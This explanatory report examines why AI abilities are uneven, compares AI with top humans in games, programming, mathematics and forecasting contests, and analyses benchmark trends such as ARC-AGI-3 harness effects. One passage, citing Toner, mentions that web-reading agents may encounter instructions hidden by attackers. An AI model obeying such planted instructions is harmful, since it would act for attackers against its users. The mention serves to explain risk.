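These theorems describe a hypothetical AI. They generously assume that a bigger system keeps everything a smaller one knew and that its new knowledge falls evenly across all tasks. Gans notes that if coverage is denser in some regions than others, hard regions can persist even in a very large system. If developers never collect data for some region, its gaps never shrink.

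Measurements on real models are harder to interpret. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, 2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models, none of them recent, for as many different ideas as they could produce on each of 155 scientific questions. The stronger models had more ideas on average, and their counts also varied more from question to question. But the number of ideas has no upper limit, so the variation could grow with the average even if relative unevenness stayed the same.

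### Rewards that a program can check

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy writes that models "spike" in ability near the domains where this training works.

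Many tasks have no such check. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner mentions business strategy, where it can take years to find out what worked. She also describes planning a child's summer around camps of different lengths, other parents' reviews and where the child's friends are going. This isn't intellectually demanding, but it would be difficult to write a program that scores the result. Narayanan makes a similar point about law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but nobody can give an AI immediate, accurate marks on millions of legal arguments.

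Automatic checks are especially important for training models to beat the best humans. A model trained only to imitate people has no examples of work better than theirs. A checker can verify a proof that no human has found, so training can continue past the human level. When people have to judge the work, progress probably becomes harder once they can no longer tell which of two answers is better.

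Models' usefulness varies even more across tasks because mistakes do more harm in some than in others. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says research tools that write a report have been more useful than agents that shop online, because a web agent takes real actions and its mistakes cost money. A shopping agent could therefore have the same error rate as a research tool and still not be worth using.

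If this explanation is right, unevenness will grow as developers put more of their effort into checkable tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest that more or different general training data may smooth out a model's abilities, while training on verifiable rewards may make them more uneven. They test neither possibility. Training on checkable tasks would cause less unevenness if skills learned on mathematics and code carried over to other work, or if developers found reliable ways to score messier tasks.

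### Training as a limited budget

Developers choose what to train for, and training runs are finite. Shu and Wei (2026) build a theory on these facts in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on the training objective. The same step changes the model's score on an ability a lot if the ability depends on those parameters in the same direction, and hardly at all otherwise. Shu and Wei give each ability a share of every step based on how much the step changes its score, then add up the shares over the run, giving larger steps more weight.

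They define jaggedness as the variance of the gains across abilities. Their central theorem is that jaggedness is at least α² times the variance of the accumulated shares, minus an error term that depends on the size of the steps. They assume that scores change smoothly, that no step makes any ability worse, and that each unit of share brings a gain between α and β, with the same limits for every ability.

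The theorem needs a stricter condition than that. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. Early in training, one ability receives two units and gains 1 from each. Later, another receives one unit and gains 2 from it. Both have gained 2, so jaggedness is zero even though the shares were uneven. The argument works if α and β are equal, because gains are then proportional to shares throughout training, but real training is unlikely to be that regular.

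Measuring jaggedness by gains rather than levels can also mislead. If a model scores 80 on one ability and 20 on another, and training adds nothing to the first and 60 to the second, jaggedness by this definition is high, even though the model now scores 80 on both.

Another theorem in the paper shows that, when the total budget is fixed, giving more of it to one ability lowers the gains the theory can guarantee for the others, unless the abilities share enough structure for training on one to help another. But the budget has not been fixed across model generations. An ability that consistently receives 1% of the updates gets ten times as many if the budget grows tenfold. The main problem for the claim that AI will eventually exceed the best humans on every task is an ability that training doesn't reward and that benefits from nothing else the model learns, because a bigger budget doesn't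 improve it.

Shu and Wei predict that scaling up a narrow objective will leave abilities uneven, and that adding explicit objectives for neglected abilities will revive them. They list experiments that could test these predictions but report none.

### An experiment with two layers

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) ran experiments on networks small enough to examine closely. The task has two layers. Each input is a board with five slots, and each of four records adds a weight to one slot. The lower layer is the five slot totals. The upper layer is a forecast of whether the next board will be low, neutral or high, which depends on the total in slot 1 and on a hidden mode. A high board switches the mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. With the mode off, the next board is low with probability 1/2 and high with probability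 1/4. With the mode on, these probabilities are swapped.

Tsiokos trained networks of about 40,000 parameters only to make the forecast, starting from three random settings, and then tested how accurately a simple classifier could read each slot's total from their internal states. For slot 1, which the forecast needs, accuracy rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% afterwards. For the four slots the forecast doesn't need, it fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. The information about those slots was not necessarily lost, since a more flexible classifier still reached about 38%, down from about 60%. In a separate version of the task, where the forecast could depend on any slot, all five totals became readable with 88–95% accuracy.

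The forecasts were very accurate on average but badly wrong in some cases. On specially constructed sequences of boards, the largest errors were about 0.25, the whole difference between the two modes. Three later networks, each tested on 24,435 boards, put 473 boards in the wrong category, and 433 of those had slot-1 totals right next to a cutoff between categories.

Networks given the right information sometimes still made many errors. The three networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, but 317, 121 and 10 when the same totals were supplied as ordinary numbers. Gaps in the training data can't explain that difference, because the data were identical.

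Another part of the study bears on whether later models keep the leads of earlier ones. Tsiokos took networks that computed the totals perfectly and trained them further on the forecast. After one update, they were right on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases. With a learning rate one-tenth as large, they were still right on 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553 after the first update. In a related run that included the totals in the training objective throughout, the networks kept almost all of their accuracy to the end.

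These are measurements of real networks, unlike the results of Gans and of Shu and Wei, but they come from one artificial task with three networks per condition. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way. If they do, unevenness will last as long as training rewards some abilities and ignores others, and broader training should reduce it.

### Missing faculties

The parameters of today's language models generally stop changing once training ends. A model can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but only while that information is in its context window, the text it can process at one time. By contrast, an employee who learns in March that the finance office rejects a certain form will still know in June. Developers can have a model save notes and reread them later, but reading notes about a skill is not the same as having practised it.

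In One Useful Thing in late 2025, Mollick cited a group of scientists who tried to map AI's abilities and found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning but very little in memory. This kind of gap should persist however much models are scaled up, then perhaps close quite suddenly if someone finds a design that learns as it works. Mollick thinks finding one may be harder than researchers expect.

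### Whether the weak points last

Mollick doubts that AI will ever cover everything people do. He also argues that even a small weakness, which he calls a bottleneck, can hold up a whole job. At the time, he judged that AI read medical images too poorly to replace doctors and agreed with people too readily to replace therapists. Clinical trials are another bottleneck, because researchers have to recruit patients and wait for results however fast an AI finds promising drugs.

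Coey uses a simple model to show why one weak part matters so much. A job consists of several tasks, and its output is the product of the worker's productivity on each. Suppose a person scores 1 on all ten tasks in a job, while an AI scores 1.5 on nine and 0.01 on the tenth. Working alone, the AI produces 1.5⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.38, less than half the person's output. If the person takes over the tenth task, the two together produce about 38. So even when one weak task prevents AI from replacing someone, AI can still transform the work if people can separate that task from the rest.

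The example also shows that if AI does catch up on its worst task, it will probably be far ahead on the others by then. Coey therefore thinks that judging AI by its worst performance is less cautious than it looks, because it gives a late signal of what AI can do.

Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives four reasons to expect model abilities to stay uneven. One is that some kinds of work are hard to check. Another is that some jobs depend on context that is hard to give a model. For example, a colleague of hers manages grants through several awkward university portals, with guidance that is sometimes out of date, and has to know whom to email, whom to call and who can approve an exception. A model that learned all this at Georgetown might have to start again at another university.

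Toner's third reason is that some settings have adversaries. Nobody wants a scientist's AI assistant to fail, but a military system has enemies who do, and an agent that reads web pages may encounter instructions hidden there by attackers. Attackers look for the weakest point, so high average performance gives little protection. Her final reason is that some work is physical, including parts of jobs that seem purely cognitive. She doubts that an AI without hands-on experience could advise on laboratory equipment, even over a video call, as well as a scientist who has tinkered with it for decades.

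Toner says that lasting jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually surpassing humans at most or all things. Her argument is about the order in which abilities arrive and how long the gaps between them last. She is arguing against people who extend a trend to its end point and ignore everything in between.

People who expect AI to catch up everywhere reply that once someone names a weakness, researchers build a test for it, developers collect data and rewards, and a later model passes. Mollick himself describes this process, using the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system. His example is slide decks. Models used to write code to build each slide, and the results were dull. That bottleneck disappeared when Google's image generator became good enough to draw an entire slide with legible text. But he adds that every such advance so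 far has left new places where people are needed.

Mathematics is a clear case of a weakness that developers fixed. Morris and colleagues recall that GPT-3, in 2020, was unreliable even at simple arithmetic. By October 2025, Toner could cite gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger still. Mathematics met all the conditions for fixing a weakness: answers that a program can check, plenty of problems, and developers who cared about improving it.

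Simple visual judgement has been harder to improve. Toner describes models from 2024 that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but had trouble determining whether two lines crossed once or twice. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 still did badly on the two visual tests described earlier. Models may have learned to answer many of the older examples, but the general weakness has persisted for several generations.

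A lack of checkable answers doesn't explain this weakness very well, since a program could draw a million pairs of lines and record how often each pair crosses. Developers may have seen little reason to work on it, or, as Erdil's account suggests, the brain's methods for seeing may be hard to match. The history of computer vision fits either explanation, since the breakthrough in recognising objects didn't lead to reliable counting.

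Fixing a weakness also depends on somebody caring enough to do it, and "every task" includes many with little commercial value. Toner mentions that once AI can do AI research, it might fix its own weaknesses without waiting for people to take an interest. That could greatly speed up fixes that a computer can test in minutes. It would help less where testing means waiting five years for a business strategy to play out, or building a machine part and trying it.

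## Head-to-head results against the best humans

Most comparisons between AI and people use whoever is available, such as paid annotators, students or a handful of professionals. Comparisons with the best people come mainly from games and contests, where rankings show who the best are. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated how long machines took to cross the human range on five tasks. Chess took about 50 years, Go and checkers more than 30 each, the video game StarCraft about 20, and recognising objects in photographs 3 years.

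Each figure depends on what counts as a beginner and as passing the best human. For most of the five, there is little evidence for at least one of those points.

### Board games

Chess has the most reliable numbers because players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how many points each player will score against the other. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 800 as a beginner's rating and 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, as the highest human rating. The first complete chess program, from 1957, probably played at about 800. About 49 years later, in 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, exceeding the highest human rating at the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851.

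Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov is famous, but one match is weak evidence of which player is stronger. A player who wins 45% of games against an opponent, with no draws, still wins a best-of-seven match about 39% of the time.

Even in 2006 the lead was small. Under the Elo formula, Rybka would have scored about 57 points in 100 games against Kasparov, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, at which Carlsen in his best form would score about 2 points in 100. (Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so comparisons with human ratings are approximate.)

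Human players have improved too, partly by studying chess programs. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and suggest that AI has arguably enhanced human play instead of supplanting it. But the highest human rating rose by only 31 points between Kasparov's peak and Carlsen's, while the best program gained more than 650 between 2006 and 2020, so Pueyo was right, at least in chess, to treat human ability as roughly constant.

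The first Go program dates from 1968, but early programs didn't play in tournaments. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) therefore relies on informed guesses that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. She puts the point when they passed the best humans in 2017. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

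Three games are very few, but Grace also cites an October 2017 result in which a newer version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. If the older version could win more than 11% of its games against him, the newer one should win more than half. This assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another. That is not guaranteed, since researchers later found odd strategies that defeat strong Go programs.

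The dates for draughts are less certain. Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television in 1956. In 1962 it beat a player whom IBM promoted as a former Connecticut champion, although he did not win that title until 1966. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts beginner level at around 1956 and champion level in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title without having won a match against him. AI Impacts took most of these dates from Wikipedia and warns that they are somewhat unreliable.

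In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team "weakly solved" draughts, meaning they found a way to play that guarantees at least a draw from the starting position. No human can beat a program that plays this way, but a human who makes no mistakes will always draw with it, as in noughts and crosses.

### Photographs, poker and eye disease

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In the usual test, a person or program makes five guesses at what a photograph shows and succeeds if one of them is right. Nobody competes at this seriously, so nobody knows how well the best human could do. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), Rick Korzekwa and four others took the test without a time limit. They were right 74% to 89% of the time, with a median of 81%, and their results set the untrained human level. The trained level came from the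 better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories. That annotator made errors on 5.1% of 1,500 images.

A neural network called AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network reached 4.5% in 2015. AI Impacts gets its figure of three years from these dates, but the second is doubtful. With 1,500 images, the annotator's true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 4% to 6.2%, so the network may not have been better than even this one person. Researchers have also found about 6% of ImageNet's labels to be wrong, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that set out to extend the AI Impacts histories.

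The same project also covers limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. A program called Loki played better than average in 1997. Eighteen years later, in 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta produced Cepheus, which plays so close to perfectly that no human can expect to beat it. The best players may have lost their lead sooner, because an earlier Alberta program, Polaris, had beaten a team of six professionals. In no-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet, programs beat professionals by a wide margin in 2017 and again at six-player tables in 2019.

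AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Programs began just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. The standard for a correct diagnosis is usually the combined opinion of several experts, and "expert level" means agreeing with that opinion about as well as a single expert does. A program can therefore reach expert level without matching the best specialist.

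| Task | Evidence for the start of the crossing | Evidence for the end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Program rated about 800, 1957 | Program rated above every human, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Informed guesses about programs, by 1987 | Win over the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Television demonstration, about 1956 | Six draws with the champion, 1994 | Over 33 |
| StarCraft | Bots that could beat new players, 1998 | Win over a leading professional, 2018 | About 20 |
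| ImageNet | Median of five informal testers, 2012 | Lower error than one trained annotator, 2015 | 3 |
| Limit hold 'em | "Better than average" program, 1997 | Practically unbeatable program, 2015 | 18 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert level | Level of individual experts | About 10 |

Only the chess, Go, draughts and poker results involve opponents close to the best humans in the world. The shortest crossing in the table, on ImageNet, also had the weakest human opponent, so the durations are weaker evidence about the pace of AI than they seem.

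### StarCraft

In StarCraft, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, with much of the map hidden. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the start of the crossing to 1998, when the game came out. People who write StarCraft programs told him that a bot could probably have beaten a beginner even then. He dates the end to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz, a professional known as MaNa. MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's world championship circuit, so Korzekwa claims only that AlphaStar had reached a "high professional level".

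AlphaStar also had advantages that no person has. DeepMind had restricted its speed, and in the second game it averaged 180 actions a minute against MaNa's 270. But *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) found that MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where it moved many units separately and precisely.

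Korzekwa then examined the five MaNa games and 15 matches between professionals. He found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 meaningful actions a minute in combat, even for five seconds. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 in every win over MaNa, with perfect accuracy. It could also see the whole visible map at once, while human players have to move a camera around it. Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he considers this harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics assumed.

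In January 2019, the professional StarCraft II player MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move the in-game camera as he did. He found a flaw in how it managed its units and kept exploiting it. This version had trained for only half as long as the ones that had beaten him earlier, so it is unclear how much the camera restriction contributed to its loss.

DeepMind later tested AlphaStar with a camera and a limit of 22 actions every five seconds, or 264 a minute, which is within the range Korzekwa found for professionals in combat. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, it outperformed 99.8% of players. That is impressive under nearly human conditions, but one player in 500 was still better, presumably including the world's best. So there is no good evidence here that AlphaStar ever beat the top StarCraft players dependably on equal terms. It is unclear whether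 it could have done so with more training.

### Programming contests

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve difficult puzzles within a time limit, and an automatic judge runs each program on hidden test cases. General-purpose language models have improved very quickly at these contests. An OpenAI system ranked in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. A year later it outscored all but five of 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

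Also in 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11, so the system would have come first if it had been officially ranked. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions.

The 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) took place in Tashkent in August. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. This account comes from the system's developers, but 24 Chasa's *Китай спечели 3 златни и 1 сребърен медал на олимпиадата по информатика*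 (2026) confirms the human winner's score.

OpenAI has stressed that it did not train its systems for particular contests, but Nvidia's team specialised its models by training them on 22,000 selected problems and developing a procedure that writes many different programs, evaluates them and refines them. On the 2025 IOI problems, training raised a smaller model's score from 130 to 291, and the procedure raised it to 468. Much of the gain therefore came from the extra work the model did on each problem during the contest, which a time limit alone doesn't restrict.

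The IOI is also a contest for teenagers. The world's best programmers are more likely to be at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, a contest between 12 leading competitors. In the algorithm division, each problem has an exact answer that a program must find efficiently. In the heuristic division, contestants try to get the highest score they can on a problem that nobody expects to solve perfectly.

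In 2025 OpenAI's model led most of the ten-hour heuristic final but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to enter the algorithm division.

In 2026 OpenAI won both the heuristic and algorithm divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem designed to favour humans, but the AI won by so much that Psyho guessed people would have needed at least a few more days to match it. In the algorithm division, it solved all five problems, including two that nobody else solved (C and E), and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300.

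The algorithm final was not easy for the AI. Two hours in, it had failed several times on both of the hardest problems, and it took about three hours to solve the first of them. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that those two were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before. He also said that six months earlier they could not have solved most of the set. The matches were exhibitions at an event that OpenAI sponsored, but they took place in public against people who were trying to win. (The organisers had offered 600,000 yen to any human who could finish first and beat the AI.)

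An AI agent can win a contest without being the best contestant overall. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 people. The problem was to plan production in a factory where machines make other machines, and the agent invented a way to value machines that were not yet running, which the problem's authors had not anticipated. Its calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro cost about $1,300. But it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that its overall rating placed it only 66th among active users.

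NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a smaller test of newer general models in November 2026, using a problem from a top-division contest on the website Codeforces. Of 519 contestants, only the overall winner solved it, nearly 110 minutes into the two-hour contest. Five days after the contest, without internet access, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote a program in 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15 and a half. Both programs gave correct answers on 10,000 small cases.

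Claude Opus 5.5 did not produce a solution on its first run. It had a conjecture and tried to write a program to check it, but the testers had switched off its tools.

The comparison favors the models because they had one problem to solve, while the humans had seven. The testers also checked the answers on their own computer instead of submitting the programs to Codeforces. For six large cases, they could check only that the two models' answers matched. It is still remarkable that two general-purpose models apparently solved a problem that almost everyone in a strong field failed to solve.

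### The Mathematical Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad must write full proofs for six problems. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores but not full marks. In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote both claimed perfect scores, according to Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026).

Both companies said their systems had a time limit and received the problems only after the students had finished. RedNote also said that nobody helped its model and that the Olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. Grading by the organisers would make the result stronger evidence than a score a company awards itself, but that claim comes from RedNote.

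Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored full marks, so even if both claims are correct, AI only tied with the top contestants. A perfect score can't show whether a system barely solved the last problem or could have solved much harder ones. The contestants are exceptional students under 20, not the world's best mathematicians, so beating them wouldn't establish that AI is better than the best humans at mathematics. Harder benchmarks such as FrontierMath can measure ability beyond the students' level, but they don't compare AI with a field of human contestants.

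### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters estimate how likely future events are, such as a US state restricting the construction of data centres by a certain date, and their estimates can be checked once the date has passed. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, launched a running comparison of people and AI in February 2026. Its professional forecasters were still ahead at that point, but it projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that the professionals also narrowly beat the bots in a tournament that ran from January to April.

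Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup with hundreds of entrants. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September an AI won the cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth.

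A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. Preseen, the AI company that finished third in the spring, wasn't in the top five in the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and says they don't necessarily show that AI is as good as human forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported stronger evidence in July 2026, when it found that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records, on the ForecastBench test. Parity here means that the difference was too small to detect, so the result does not show that AI is ahead.

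Some earlier studies claimed that AI had beaten superforecasters, but they mostly tested models on events that had already happened, so a model could find the outcomes in its training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) discusses one such study with 177 questions. The score was the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower was better. The model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, but only after researchers had statistically adjusted the model's probabilities. Without the adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Live tournaments avoid the problem of leaked outcomes because the events haven't happened yet.

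AI may also be winning at forecasting without having better judgement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, because it lacks the feel for events that comes from living through them. But in half an hour AI can do research that would take the paper's author a week. For one cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The tournament rewards accurate forecasts, and enough research can apparently make up for weaker judgement.

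### Faster crossings, where someone keeps score

The contests differ in who did the scoring and in how strong the human field was:

| Contest | AI result | Best human result | How official it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | Outside the official ranking |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | 2nd | 1st | Exhibition at the event |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | 1st | 2nd | Contest ranking |
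| IMO 2026 | Perfect score, two systems | Perfect score, seven people | Company claims; RedNote says organisers graded its work |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | 1st, by a wide margin | 2nd | Exhibition at the event |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | 8,300 points | 4,300 points | Exhibition at the event |
| IOI 2026 | 535.4 points | 498.27 points | Developers' claim |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | 1st | 3rd | Tournament ranking |

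The AtCoder finals are the strongest evidence, because the opponents were among the best in the world and the AI's lead was large. Even without the company claims, the evidence shows that AI has passed champion level on some difficult intellectual tasks.

AI also reached the top of programming contests quickly. In chess, machines took about 49 years to get from beginner to champion. At the IOI, they went from the middle of the field to above the winner in two years, and in AtCoder's algorithm division they went from not being good enough to compete to first place in one year. These periods do not cover the same range of skill, though. A student in the middle of the IOI field is already one of the best young programmers in their country, so the two years cover only the upper part of the human range.

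These tasks all have fixed rules and a way to decide who did better. The same scoring often provides the verifiable rewards used to improve AI, so head-to-head results come largely from the tasks that suit AI best. Work such as running a hospital ward has no comparable contest, and it would be hard to agree on how to judge one.

Even the factory problem in AtCoder's December contest came with a stated goal, a full list of constraints and a formula for the score. Working these out is the hardest part of many real jobs. A production manager has to do much of it, often with information from people who disagree.

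Results can also change when conditions are less controlled. Eye-screening programs had already reached expert level in published studies when seven algorithms were compared on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that most of them did no better than human graders. The algorithms' sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom they correctly flagged, ranged from 51% to 86%.

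By November 2026, AI equalled or beat the top humans on standard forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But decision makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how a new policy would affect crime. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and experts there still thought it was behind the top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because if the government never adopts the policy, nobody finds out what would have happened.

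## Benchmark scores over successive model generations

Contests with top humans are rare, so most evidence about progress from one model generation to the next comes from benchmarks. Early models often score close to zero on a new test, and later models score higher. Eventually the best scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good models from better ones, which is called saturation. Epoch AI notes that near 0% and 100%, models of very different ability get similar scores. After a test saturates, someone releases a harder one and the pattern repeats.

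### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The clearest example is a series of puzzles that ordinary people can solve. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 as a test that a program could not pass by memorising. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, objects might fall as if pulled by gravity, or everything except the largest shape might disappear. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

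People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. In a 2020 competition, the best program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models bigger helped very little. By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5%, using systems that kept training on the examples in each puzzle as they solved it. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, became the first language models to make real progress. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

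ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as the first version, but the rules take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds for each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025, o3 at its medium setting solved 53.0% of the first set and 3.0% of the second. No system scored higher on the second set, and the developers treat anything below 5% as noise. Fourteen months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the second set.

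ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid, in which players must work out what the controls do and how to win. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the test set-up. A forecast made in May by extending the trend would have predicted no progress.

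The scoring rule makes such a sudden rise more likely. The score for each level is the human baseline's number of moves divided by the model's, squared. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that needs 40 gets about 6%, one that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 10 gets 100%. The first halving adds 19 points and the second adds 75. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that plays the first three as efficiently as the baseline and fails the fourth scores 40%. If it needs twice as many moves on those three, it scores 10%.

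The squaring probably explains only part of the rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from understanding games that earlier models never figured out.

### Two scores on one day

A model plays a game through a harness, the software that shows it each new picture and passes on its moves. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. A person playing under the Standard harness's conditions would have to write a note after each move and then forget everything else.

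Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Remembering its earlier work therefore helped Astra much more than thinking harder about each move.

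The Standard harness is the better guide to progress between generations because it treats every developer's model the same way. Scores on it rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, to 62.7% for Astra. Many news reports, including one by TNW, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effects of a better model and a better set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that a better set-up alone could triple Sol's scores.

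The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because people don't lose their train of thought between moves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to any customer and weren't developed for the test. He rightly objects to harnesses built around the benchmark. In the foundation's early trials, a harness designed by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

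With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected efficiency to go on separating people from AI even after AI learned to finish the games. (Efficiency here means moves, not money. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.)

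### Who set the ARC baselines

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from nearly 500 members of the public, whom the foundation paid at least $115 for a 90-minute session. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed that level.

That is a higher standard than the average person, because people who gave up or got stuck don't count, but it is far below the best human. On the normal curve used earlier, the best of ten people is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 8 billion is about 6.4 above it. The foundation also recorded the fewest moves any tester needed on each level, which would be a stricter comparison, but it measured Astra against the median. Astra failed to beat the median on 4% of levels.

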